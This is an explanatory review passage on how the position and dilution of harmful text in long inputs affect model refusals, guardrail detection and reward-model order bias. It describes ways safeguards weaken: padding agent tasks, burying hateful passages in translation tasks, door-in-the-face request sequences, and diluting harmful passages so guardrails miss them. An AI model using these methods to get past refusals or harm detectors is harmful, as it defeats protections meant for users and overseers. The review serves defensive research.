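Besides newer models, several differences between the tests probably help explain why scores were 95% here but mostly below 55% in *LongSafety*. The requests in the newer test were blatant enough that every model handled them all safely without padding, whereas no model handled all of *LongSafety*'s requests safely, even when given the instruction alone. The padding was an unrelated book, and unrelated documents were the milder condition when Lu and colleagues compared them with related ones. Each case also needed only one safe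 reply. Together, the results suggest that a long prompt need not weaken refusals of blatant requests, but they don't establish how it affects refusals of less blatant ones.

Neither study isolates placement. Fu and colleagues put each request at a random point, which averages over positions instead of comparing them.

### Padding before or after an agent's task

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested how padding affects refusals by agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as web search. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools that pairs harmful multi-step tasks, such as running a disinformation campaign, with harmless counterparts. They chose the task versions with the most detailed instructions to keep difficulty from interfering. They inserted up to 200,000 tokens of padding, either between the system prompt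 and the task or after the task.

Padding the prompt with random tokens after the task raised one model's refusal rate and lowered another's. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast, from xAI, started at about 80% and refused less often as the padding grew. Hadeliya and colleagues report a fall to about 10% in the abstract but a halving in the results section, which would leave the rate near 40%. Refusals fall in both accounts, but the figures differ too much for either to be a reliable estimate.

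GPT-5 refused at a consistently high rate. DeepSeek V3.1's refusal rate was fairly stable until the padding approached the limit of its context window, then rose sharply.

Fewer refusals did not mean that Grok completed more harmful tasks. Its score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so by then it could hardly complete anything. If $r$ is the refusal rate and $k$ is how much of a task the agent completes when it doesn't refuse, the harm score, which measures how much of a harmful task gets done, is roughly

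$$\text{harm score} \approx (1-r)\,k.$$

A fall in $r$ raises this number and a fall in $k$ lowers it. When $k$ is near zero, the refusal rate has almost no effect on it.

The same formula accounts for the drop in GPT-4.1 nano's harm score. Its score on harmless tasks halved, from about 80% to 40%, and the share of harmful tasks that it didn't refuse fell from 95% to 60%. Multiplying the two changes gives $0.5 \times 0.60/0.95 \approx 0.32$, or about a third of the original harm score, which matches the threefold decrease that Hadeliya and colleagues report. Lost competence and extra refusals both contributed to the drop, but lost competence contributed more.

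Hadeliya and colleagues compared positions using harm scores, not refusal rates. For both GPT-4.1 nano and Grok, harm scores fell more slowly when the padding came before the task than when it came after. The lower scores with padding after the task could come from more refusals, less competence or both. Lower competence is the more likely cause for Grok, because its refusals fell along with its harm score when the padding came after the task. The comparison shows that placement affects how well an agent carries out a task, but it leaves open whether placement also affects refusals.

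Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the new refusals, in which case a rising refusal rate isn't evidence of greater caution. Some refusals also came only after the agent had used a tool. These delayed refusals were a small share of the total, but the share grew as the padding got longer, especially for Grok. A simple count doesn't distinguish an agent that searches for harmful material and then declines to post it from one that refuses at the start.

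### Harmful text inside a harmless task

In the cleanest test of placement, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) moved a harmful passage rather than a harmful request. For *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, they asked models to do ordinary tasks, such as translation, on texts that were partly harmful. Their main experiment includes GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but they ran the position test only on six older models.

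Each text in the position test had five passages of about 100 tokens, one hateful and four harmless. The researchers moved each of 94 hateful passages through all five positions, keeping the text's length and harmful share constant. Two people labeled every reply because automatic harm detectors are themselves sensitive to where harmful text appears.

The models split into two groups. In translation, Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 Turbo produced harmful output most often when the passage was somewhere in the middle. Llama 3 8B's rate peaked at 80% in the third position and Llama 2's at 51% in the fourth. The models generally produced harmful output less often when the passage came last, and for Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo the rate was lowest there. When the models were asked to write posts on the text's topic, the differences were much smaller, though mostly in the same direction.

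Vicuna 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the opposite pattern, with less harmful output from the middle of the text than from the start. When the researchers read the replies, they found that the two models had skipped the middle rather than refused more often. Someone who measured only harmful output would therefore mistake this failure for safety.

It is unclear whether the other four models failed to notice the harm or noticed it and translated anyway. A separate test, in which the hateful passage was the whole text, gives a partial answer. When the prompt asked for a safety check first, harmful output fell below 5% for five of the six models and from 100% to 28% for the sixth, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In almost every case, the models' actions matched their own safety verdicts, with agreement above 93%.

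Chu and colleagues conclude that the models can recognize harmful content but don't always do so unless prompted. That is plausible, but all 94 texts in this test were hateful, so a model that flagged almost everything when asked to check would produce the same result. Since Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts mostly change the threshold, the test also needs harmless texts, especially ones that mention sensitive subjects. Running the check with the passage in each of the five positions would also be more informative. If the middle position still produced the most harmful output, the models would be missing harm there even when asked to check for it.

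The study counts every harmful output as a failure, though people disagree about whether a model should refuse to translate a hateful text. A content moderator might have good reason to ask for a translation. This disagreement affects what the rates can show about safety, but not the finding that the rates change with position.

### System messages and user messages

A developer can put the same text in the system message or in the user's message. Moving it changes both its position and its authority, because the system message comes first and models learn to give it more authority. Separating the two effects would require changing the text's role without changing its position.

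*Position is Power* (2025), the closest published test, measured bias rather than refusals. It placed the same demographic information in either the system prompt or the user prompt of six commercial models and compared how the models described different groups. The descriptions were generally more biased when the information was in the system prompt, though GPT-4o mini was an exception in one comparison. Location and role together can therefore change a model's output on a sensitive subject. Testing whether they also change refusals would require putting the same harmful and harmless requests in both places.

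### Requests earlier in the conversation

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested a technique from social psychology in which someone makes a large request, gets refused and then asks for something smaller. In a 1975 field experiment, people agreed to the smaller request 50% of the time after refusing the larger one, compared with 17% when asked directly.

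Jordan wrote 60 small requests, each asking for a negative opinion about some type of real institution. The larger request was a more extreme version of the small one. Nine models answered each small request ten times in every condition. The final reply counted as compliance only if two judges from other companies agreed that the model had fully complied. The table gives compliance with the small request, which had identical wording in every column.

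| Model | Asked directly (%) | After a harmless question (%) | After a larger request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 32.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 37.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
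| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |

Compliance more than doubled for Opus 5 and also rose for the other Opus models and Sonnet 5. It fell by 15.5 to 23 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Haiku 4.5. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied at similar rates when asked directly, so their starting points don't explain why they moved in opposite directions.

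The choice of baseline changes the result. A harmless first question on the same subject as the small request lowered compliance for all nine models, by almost 18 points on average. If Jordan had compared the larger request only with that condition, the technique would have appeared to work on every model, including the three where it backfired. Safety benchmarks that test each request in a new conversation measure refusals only on the first turn, and a model's refusal rate may be quite different one turn later.

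Another control began with a larger request on an unrelated subject. This raised compliance by 16.8 points for Opus 5, less than half the effect of the related request, and by 10.7 points for Opus 4.5, but lowered it significantly for five models. The related request produced more compliance than the unrelated one in all nine models, although the difference was tiny for some. Compliance therefore depended on which request the model had refused, as well as on whether it had refused one.

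This isn't a pure order effect, because no condition reverses the two requests. The earlier request adds text that is absent when the small request is asked directly, and it also moves the small request to a later turn. A stricter test would give models both requests in both orders and compare compliance with each. The two harmless and unrelated controls come close to this by keeping an earlier turn, but they change its content.

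Competence can't explain these results, since the conversations are short and the models could easily answer the question. A change in a single refusal threshold doesn't fit Opus 5's results very well either. Jordan also tested six models on requests from public benchmarks, mostly for usable material such as instructions or code. None complied significantly more after a larger request, and Opus 5's compliance was 13.3 points lower. A general increase in willingness to comply should have raised compliance on both kinds of request. Jordan's explanation is that models try to stay consistent with the refusal they have just written. Giving an opinion may not contradict that refusal, whereas providing a smaller amount of the refused material would.

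The benchmark result comes from one conversation per request and condition, so it is much noisier than the main experiment. It also covers only requests that a model sometimes answered and sometimes refused when asked directly. These made up 2% to 15% of the requests each model had initially refused. Jordan filtered the 60 opinion questions in a similar way, keeping only those that Opus 5 refused at least once in four tries. Both sets therefore favor borderline requests, where a small change in the refusal threshold can greatly change compliance.

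## Harm detectors when the harmful text moves within a long input

A harm detector only has to identify harmful text, not carry out the request, so it can't look safer by becoming less competent, as some models did in the refusal studies. If it misses more harm in longer inputs, it offers less protection.

### A harmful passage in neutral text

For *LongGuard*, published in August 2026, Chen and colleagues took about 15,200 safe and unsafe passages from 17 safety benchmarks. They inserted each passage into Wikipedia text at a depth of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The inputs had eight lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words. Some represented user prompts and others represented model responses. To keep the Wikipedia text harmless, the researchers first ran it through a set of guardrails and discarded every chunk that any of them flagged.

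They tested 13 guardrails, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting, for a total of 15 configurations. Average unsafe recall fell from 73% on the shortest inputs to 23% on the longest. The table gives unsafe recall for five of the guardrails.

| Guardrail | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% |
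| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% |
| Nemotron Guard V2 | 64.4% | 47.3% | 17.1% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

WildGuard called harmful text safe less often than its 0.1% recall suggests, because about 40% of its outputs at that length weren't valid verdicts and the researchers counted each one as an error. A platform that blocked everything its guardrail failed to label would stop some of the harmful passages counted as missed. The longest inputs also exceeded the 32,000-token context window of Mistral 7B, the model underlying WildGuard, but that can't explain most of the fall in recall, which was already below 14% at 4,096 words.

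### Lower sensitivity and a higher threshold

*LongGuard* includes safe passages, so its results can be used to distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a higher threshold for flagging anything. The next table gives $d'$ and $c$, calculated with the earlier formulas, for three guardrails that gave no invalid outputs at the longest input length.

| Guardrail | Words | Flags unsafe | Flags safe | $d'$ | $c$ |
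|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 256 | 66.1% | 7.9% | 1.83 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 32,768 | 14.5% | 1.8% | 1.05 | 1.58 |
| PolyGuard | 256 | 91.9% | 32.8% | 1.84 | −0.48 |
| PolyGuard | 32,768 | 50.3% | 22.2% | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 256 | 87.9% | 15.3% | 2.19 | −0.07 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 32,768 | 33.5% | 4.8% | 1.24 | 1.05 |

All three detectors became worse at telling unsafe passages from safe ones and less likely to flag either kind. Lowering the threshold would therefore recover some of the lost recall, but it would also flag more safe passages. At a $d'$ of 1.05, Llama Guard 3 would have to flag about 26% of safe passages to get its recall back to 66%, compared with the 8% it flagged at that recall in the shortest inputs.

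### Dilution and length

In the control without dilution, where copies of the unsafe passage fill the whole input, recall fell from 85% at 256 words to 68% at 32,768 words. With neutral filler, it fell from 76% to 25% over the same range. Recall therefore drops with length even when the whole input is harmful, but only by about a third as much as with neutral filler.

This points to dilution as the main cause, although the control isn't perfect. Repeating a passage hundreds of times gives a guardrail hundreds of chances to detect it, and also places copies at the start and end of the input, where guardrails detect harm best.

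### The effect of position alone

To isolate the effect of position, Chen and colleagues compare inputs of equal length. They measure the gap between average recall at the two ends and average recall at the three middle depths, subtracting the second from the first. For prompts, the gap was 6.7 points at 256 words and 30.9 points at 16,384. For responses, it grew from 0.1 to 17.9 points.

In responses, guardrails detected harm best at the start at every length, and no better at the end than in the middle. In prompts, they detected harm better at both ends than in the middle up to 16,384 words, but doubling that length cut recall at the end from 55% to 31%. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that guardrails check both ends of a user's message for instructions and the start of a reply for safety cues.

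Guardrails also differed widely. At 8,192 and 16,384 words, the gap was 44 points for Nemotron Reasoning 4B, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard performed well at every depth. WildGuard and ShieldGemma missed nearly all harmful text at every depth, so their small position effect is not evidence of robustness.

These comparisons are less controlled than the test by Chu and colleagues, who moved the same hateful passages through every position. *LongGuard* has only two inputs per passage, one for each kind of filler. Each depth therefore has its own set of passages, and some of the difference between depths could come from the passages.

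The position figures also help correct the estimate of dilution. Three of the five depths are in the middle, so moving every passage to an end would raise average recall by three fifths of the gap between the ends and the middle. At 32,768 words, that gap averaged 17 points across prompts and responses, so the gain would be about 10 points. The difference between filler and repetition at that length was 42 points. Position could account for roughly a quarter of that difference, and dilution and the extra copies would account for the rest.

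### From attention to the verdict

When a guardrail computes its verdict, attention weights that add up to 1 determine how much each earlier token contributes. In six guardrails, Chen and colleagues measured the share of this weight on the harmful passage, the margin between the "unsafe" and "safe" scores, and how often the guardrail detected the harm.

All three fell as the filler grew. Between the shortest and longest inputs, the weight on the harmful passage shrank by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, while its share of the text shrank by a factor of up to 128, so the guardrails still picked it out to some extent. The margin shrank in all six guardrails, and in several it often dropped below zero, which changed the verdict to "safe". When the passage filled the whole input, the weight on it rose slightly and the margin did not generally decline.

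The three measures were still correlated after the researchers adjusted for length. The partial correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't establish causation. The 48 data points also come from only six guardrails, each measured at eight lengths, so they aren't independent, and the very small p-values make the results look more certain than they are.

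Two interventions provide better evidence. In inputs of 8,192 words or more, the researchers hid everything except the harmful passage and the prompt template, which raised recall from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they showed an equal amount of random filler instead of the harmful passage, recall fell to 24.0%, so shortening the visible text was not enough to improve recall. The 24.0% also shows that a guardrail can flag an unsafe input without detecting what makes it unsafe.

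The second intervention changed the model's attention. A model has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights, and in these guardrails the top 5% of heads carried 28% to 52% of the attention to the harmful passage. Chen and colleagues selected the 5% of heads that most consistently gave more attention to the passage than to the filler, and multiplied their attention to the passage by 2, 4 and 8. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, respectively. Boosting randomly chosen heads in the same way had almost no effect. So attention in these heads influences the verdict, but even the strongest boost raised recall less than a third as much as hiding the filler did.

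### Judging chunks and sharpening attention

Chen and colleagues used these findings to design two fixes that need no retraining. The first, chunking, divides the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, runs the guardrail on each piece, and flags the whole input if any piece is judged unsafe. A harmful passage then makes up a much larger share of the text being judged, and its depth in the full document no longer matters. The second fix concentrates the selected heads' attention on the tokens they already attend to most. Unlike the multiplication experiment, it doesn't require knowing where the harmful text is, but it does require access to the model's internals.

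Both fixes choose their settings according to the input's length and whether it is a prompt or a response. They run the ordinary guardrail first and keep any "unsafe" verdict. The table compares the fixes for six guardrails. The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of flagged inputs that are unsafe.

| | Original | Chunking | Sharpened heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score for unsafe inputs | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
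| Safe inputs wrongly flagged | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Tokens processed, shortest inputs | 1× | 1.44× | 1.48× |
| Tokens processed, longest inputs | 1× | 2.94× | 1.76× |

Across five test sets, chunking improved the main score by an average of 21.8 points and sharpening by 12.6. Weaker guardrails accounted for most of the gain. Chunking added 40 points for both Nemotron guardrails, but 1.8 for Qwen3Guard and nothing for PolyGuard. Chunking also caught every attack that filled a prompt with harmful examples, but these attacks suit the method because nearly every chunk contains harm. It should do worse when each part of a text looks harmless and only the combination is dangerous.

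False alarms are the main cost, because every extra chunk is another chance to make one. If the guardrail wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless chunks, independently, the chance that it flags a harmless document of $N$ chunks is

$$1-(1-f)^N.$$

With 64-word chunks, the longest inputs had 512 chunks, and the guardrails wrongly flagged 75% of the safe inputs. Fewer than three false alarms per thousand chunks are enough to produce that rate. With 512-word chunks, the guardrails wrongly flagged 35%. The rate would probably be higher for ordinary documents, since the researchers had removed filler that guardrails tended to flag.

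### Detectors that lose less in long inputs

When Chen and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia text with chat conversations, computer code or Chinese text, average unsafe recall for six guardrails still dropped by 33 to 41 points between the shortest and longest inputs.

Retrieved documents cause a similar shift, but with a different relation to length. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested five guardrails on 6,795 harmful queries, with and without harmless Wikipedia documents like those a search system adds to a prompt. Adding five documents changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. About 14% of verdicts on safe queries also changed, but most of those changes corrected false alarms. In both cases the harmless text made a "safe" verdict more likely, which matches the higher threshold in the *LongGuard* results.

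However, adding the first document caused most of the effect. Going from one to ten made little further difference for most guardrails, so She and colleagues doubt that length or the number of documents is the main cause. If dilution alone were responsible, ten documents should have had a larger effect than one, because the short query becomes a much smaller part of the prompt. She and colleagues used shorter inputs than most of those in *LongGuard* and combined the query and documents in a standard template, which may have made the query easier to find. Testing the same queries both in the template and inside an article would show whether the template matters.

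The clearest example of dilution comes from a simpler kind of detector. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. If it averages a score over all tokens, and harmful tokens make up a share $s$ of the input, its result is

$$\text{score} = s\,a + (1-s)\,b,$$

where $a$ is the average score of harmful tokens and $b$ that of harmless ones. As $s$ approaches zero, the harmful part stops mattering, wherever it is.

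Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested both probes and prompted language models on requests for help with cyberattacks. The short prompts had fewer than 10,000 tokens. The long ones surrounded a request with code and came close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
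|---|---|---|---|
| Probe averaging all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe with learned attention weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro missed no more attacks in the long prompts than in the short ones, although the long prompts were far longer than anything in *LongGuard*. Long inputs therefore don't always cause a large drop in detection, at least when a capable general model is looking for one kind of harm. Taking the highest-scoring window also protected the probe from dilution, for the same reason that chunking works. It carries the same risk of false positives, since another probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but flagged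 44% of the long harmless prompts.

These results provide little evidence about placement. Kramár and colleagues put the request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code, but they combine the three positions in one figure. They did not put the request in the middle of the text, where the guardrails in *LongGuard* did worst.

### Finding harmful sentences in a list

Some moderation systems need to identify which parts of an input are harmful. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested how well three small general-purpose models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, do this. Each prompt contained a numbered list of sentences, mostly from social media posts and Wikipedia comments, and the model had to list the numbers of any that were toxic, offensive or hateful. The lists ranged from 600 to 6,000 tokens,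 with some longer ones for Qwen and Mistral. The researchers ran 128 trials per setting, each with a new random selection of sentences.

To test position, the researchers put all the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third of the list. The models were usually best at detecting harmful sentences in the first third and worst in the last. Mistral was an exception on toxic and offensive language, which it detected slightly better in the middle third.

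This test used only 1,500-token inputs, and harmful sentences always made up 25% of the list. When they were all placed in one third of the list, about three quarters of that third was harmful. The test therefore moved a dense block of abuse, whereas *LongGuard* moved a single passage that could be less than 1% of the text. The models also had to list their answers in ascending order, so a model that stopped too early would miss harm at the end even if it had recognized it.

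Dilution had a similar effect in both studies. When Ghorbanpour and Fraser added harmless sentences to a fixed number of harmful ones, recall and precision both fell. This also made the list longer, so the drop could have come from dilution, length or both. A second test separated the two by holding length fixed. At every length, recall rose when the harmful share increased from 5% to 50%.

Precision is weaker evidence because it depends on how common harmful sentences are. Suppose a model finds 80% of harmful sentences and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Its precision is 30% when harmful sentences make up 5% of the input and 89% when they make up half, although its ability hasn't changed.

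The models also estimated the amount of harm much better than its location. The share of sentences they listed was usually close to the true share, but they often listed the wrong ones. A moderation team that checked only the total number of flagged comments could miss this failure.

### What the two designs can support

The studies found that harmful text is easier to miss when harmless text surrounds it, and that detection is usually good at the start of the input. *LongGuard* found detection better at the end than in the middle at every length except the longest, but Ghorbanpour and Fraser found it worst at the end. These two studies used different models, tasks and amounts of harmful text, so no single position effect can be assumed for a new moderation system.

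*LongGuard* is the better guide for a service that uses a guardrail to classify a whole document at once. Its results are a good reason to test that guardrail with the document lengths and positions of harmful text expected in use, and to consider splitting documents into chunks. Its miss rates don't transfer directly, because a harmful passage inserted into an encyclopedia article differs from harm that develops naturally over a long conversation. Chen and colleagues call for tests on naturally occurring text.

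Shuffled sentences do not form a connected text, so they are a poor imitation of a document, as Ghorbanpour and Fraser acknowledge. They are closer to the unrelated comments that a platform sends to a model in one batch to save money. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) studied such batches for harm in social media comments, grading of short answers and star ratings. They assigned the same 2,000 items per task to different random batches of 25. This changed 11% to 22% of harm and grading decisions for five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and 6% to 15% for four models with 14 to 32 billion.

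The effect came mostly from an item's position in the batch and the order of the other items, and less from which items shared the batch. Overall accuracy barely changed because shifts in opposite directions canceled out, but a stable average doesn't help someone whose comment a platform removes. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one per prompt and reusing the stored computation for the shared instructions, which recovers most of the savings from batching.

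## Order effects in reward models

A mistake in a reward can carry over into everything that the model trained on it later writes, whereas a moderation mistake caused by the order of a batch affects one comment.

A generative reward model that compares two responses can favor one because of its position, as any other judge can. A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so order can affect its score only within the text it reads, such as in a list of options in the prompt.

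For a scalar reward model, training compares the rewards of different responses to the same prompt, so prompt order does harm only when it changes the difference $r(x,y)-r(x,y')$ between two responses' rewards. If a new order raised every response's reward by the same amount, the comparison would stay the same.

### Moving the correct answer inside the prompt

Fein and colleagues tested five scalar reward models for order effects, using questions from four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and math. A model got a question right if it gave the correct answer a higher reward than the wrong ones. The researchers then moved the correct answer to a different position among the options and scored the question again.

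In one version, the prompt lists the options as A to D and the response gives both the letter and the answer. The letter changes with the position, so this version can't separate their effects. The other version puts the options into a sentence ("The answer is either...") and the response contains only the answer. The correct response is identical wherever the answer appears in the sentence, so the letter can't explain any difference. The table shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between listing the correct answer first and last in the sentence.

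| Reward model | Grade-school math | MMLU (academic subjects) | PlausibleQA (facts) | BIG-bench (mixed tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 37.2 | 19.1 | 12.8 | 24.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 4.4 | 3.3 | 9.5 | 21.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 9.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 18.2 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 24.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, favored the last option, and the other four favored the first. Skywork-Llama-8B led the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, but its gap was 24.3 points on grade-school math and only 1.8 on MMLU. The gap was largest in math for three of the models and on BIG-bench for both Qwen-based models, although Fein and colleagues say that the effect is larger in math than elsewhere. A reward model that shows little order effect on one kind of question may therefore show a large one on another.

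Results were similar for the lettered version. The standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions ranged from 0.8 points for Skywork-Llama-8B on MMLU to 27.7 points for DeBERTa on math.

All of these questions test knowledge, reasoning or math, not safety. A safety version could list several actions an agent might take, as in the *History Anchors* scenarios, and check whether the reward for choosing the safe action depends on where that action appears in the list.

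### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the position effect without retraining. Before a scalar reward model produces its score, it represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$. The researchers averaged $\mathbf{h}$ over examples with the chosen answer in one position, did the same for another position, and took the difference. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that tracks position. They then subtracted the part of $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along it:

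$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in $\mathbf{h}$, with weights $\mathbf{w}$, the subtraction lowers it by $(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{p})$. The reward therefore changes only to the extent that it depended on $\mathbf{p}$. The subtraction also removes anything else that lies along $\mathbf{p}$.

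The improvement varied by model and benchmark. For DeBERTa, the first-to-last gap fell from 37.2 to 8.7 points on math, but only from 19.1 to 18.2 on MMLU. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the math gap fell from 24.3 to 19.1. Across all 40 comparisons (five models, four benchmarks, and two versions of the test), the position effect became significantly smaller in 19 and significantly larger in two.

A separate check suggests why removing position information often had little effect. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, a simple classifier identified the answer's position from the activations with a score of 0.935, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the researchers removed one direction from the activations, the score fell to 0.524. Yet in the lettered test, their correction reduced this model's spread across positions only from 9.2 to 6.8 points on PlausibleQA, and not at all on MMLU. Position may already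 have influenced the model's assessment of the answer in earlier layers, in which case removing position information at the end comes too late.

The correction hardly affected general accuracy. On RewardBench 2, which includes safety questions, the four newer models' scores changed by at most 0.7 points and DeBERTa's fell from 26.4% to 24.3%. The correction did change the size of the rewards. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the average difference in reward between preferred and rejected responses shrank from 10.7 to 6.9. Depending on the training method, developers who apply the correction might have to readjust how strongly the reward influences training.

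### Fixed, flipped and random order

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest test of order effects in generative reward models. The paper's model, Rubric-ARM, writes a list of criteria for each request and then compares two responses against it. Xu, Liu and colleagues tested Rubric-ARM and four other models on six benchmarks in three settings, with the responses in the dataset's order, in reverse order, or in a random order for each pair. The table shows accuracy on PPE-IFEval, where one response in each pair follows a checkable instruction correctly. The last column gives the difference between each model's best and worst settings, averaged over all six benchmarks.

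| Reward model | One fixed order | The reverse order | Random order | Average variation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 29.6% | 75.8% | 51.0% | 22.1 |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek) | 52.8% | 54.7% | 51.0% | 6.2 |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen) | 54.8% | 50.4% | 55.2% | 4.6 |
| Rubric-RM | 70.8% | 67.2% | 67.0% | 2.5 |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.8% | 71.0% | 70.8% | 1.3 |

RRM-7B looks competent in one order and far worse than chance in the other. Suppose that a model's accuracy is $a_1$ when the correct response comes first and $a_2$ when it comes second, and that the dataset puts the correct response first in a share $s$ of pairs. Then

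$$\text{difference between the orders} = (2s-1)(a_1-a_2), \qquad \text{average of the orders} = \frac{a_1+a_2}{2}.$$

RRM-7B averages 52.7%, close to its score in random order. It could barely distinguish the responses, but a benchmark that used only the favorable order would have reported 75.8%.

The first formula also shows how this kind of test can miss a bias. If the dataset puts the correct response first exactly half the time, $2s-1$ is zero and the two orders give the same accuracy, however strong the slot preference. RRM-7B's accuracy moved by 46.2 points on PPE-IFEval, so that dataset can't be balanced in this way. Rubric-ARM's accuracy changed by only 0.8 points on it. Apart from sampling error, this means that Rubric-ARM's accuracy differs by less than 2 points depending on whether the correct response is first or second.

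The smaller differences between models are less reliable, since the researchers report no reruns. On another benchmark, FollowBench, RRM-7B scored 65.5% in random order, higher than in either fixed order (53.8% and 64.7%). A random mixture of the two orders should score between them, so chance must account for several points of the random-order score.

Xu, Liu and colleagues credit Rubric-ARM's stability partly to shuffling the responses during training. However, they compare different models rather than the same model trained with and without shuffling. Their benchmarks cover chat and instruction following but not the safety questions in the original RewardBench.

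### Training a reward model to give consistent verdicts

Shuffling removes any reward for favoring a slot, but it doesn't penalize doing so. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty. It trains a judge on 22,000 synthetic pairs, each with a known better response, and puts both orders of each pair in the same batch. The judge earns a reward only if it picks the better response in both orders. The next table shows the average reward for three ways of handling a pair whose responses the judge can't tell apart.

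| Behavior | Reward for each correct verdict | Reward only if both are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the same slot | 0.5 | 0 |
| Guesses separately each time | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Picks the same response both times, by an arbitrary rule | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A judge that can't identify the better response loses nothing by always choosing the first slot under the ordinary reward, but this is the worst strategy under the stricter reward. Its best strategy is then to follow any rule based on content, such as always choosing the longer response. Training with the stricter reward can therefore make a judge consistent on difficult pairs without making it accurate on them.

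The training raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 32.3% to 42.0% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 48.6% to 60.0% for a 70-billion-parameter one. A verdict counted as correct only if it was right in both orders, so these gains combine better judgment with lower sensitivity to order. Whitehouse and colleagues also train a version that scores one response at a time, so the order of the pair cannot affect its scores.

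*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a different kind of consistency. The model judges each pair several times, and a verdict earns a reward if it matches the majority of the current verdicts combined with those from earlier rounds of training. Written critiques that resemble each other earn a smaller reward. The method does not compare verdicts across the two orders of a pair.

It reduced order sensitivity all the same. On RewardBench, the share of pairs that Qwen3-4B judged correctly in both orders rose from 69.7% to 74.2%, compared with 71.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning with human labels. The published figures also allow an estimate of how often verdicts flipped. If $a$ is accuracy in a single order and $b$ is the share of pairs judged correctly in both, each flipped pair is correct in exactly one order, so

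$$a = b + \frac{\text{flip rate}}{2}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = 2(a-b).$$

Single-order accuracy was 78.6% for the original model, 80.0% after ordinary training and 80.3% with ConsistRM. The corresponding flip rates were roughly 18%, 17% and 12%. The last two models had almost the same single-order accuracy, so better judgment can't explain the difference in their flip rates.

This result is encouraging, but the method doesn't guarantee it, because the scheme would also reward a model that always chose the first slot. RewardBench includes safety questions, but Liang and colleagues don't report order effects for them separately.

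### A slot preference that reversed during training

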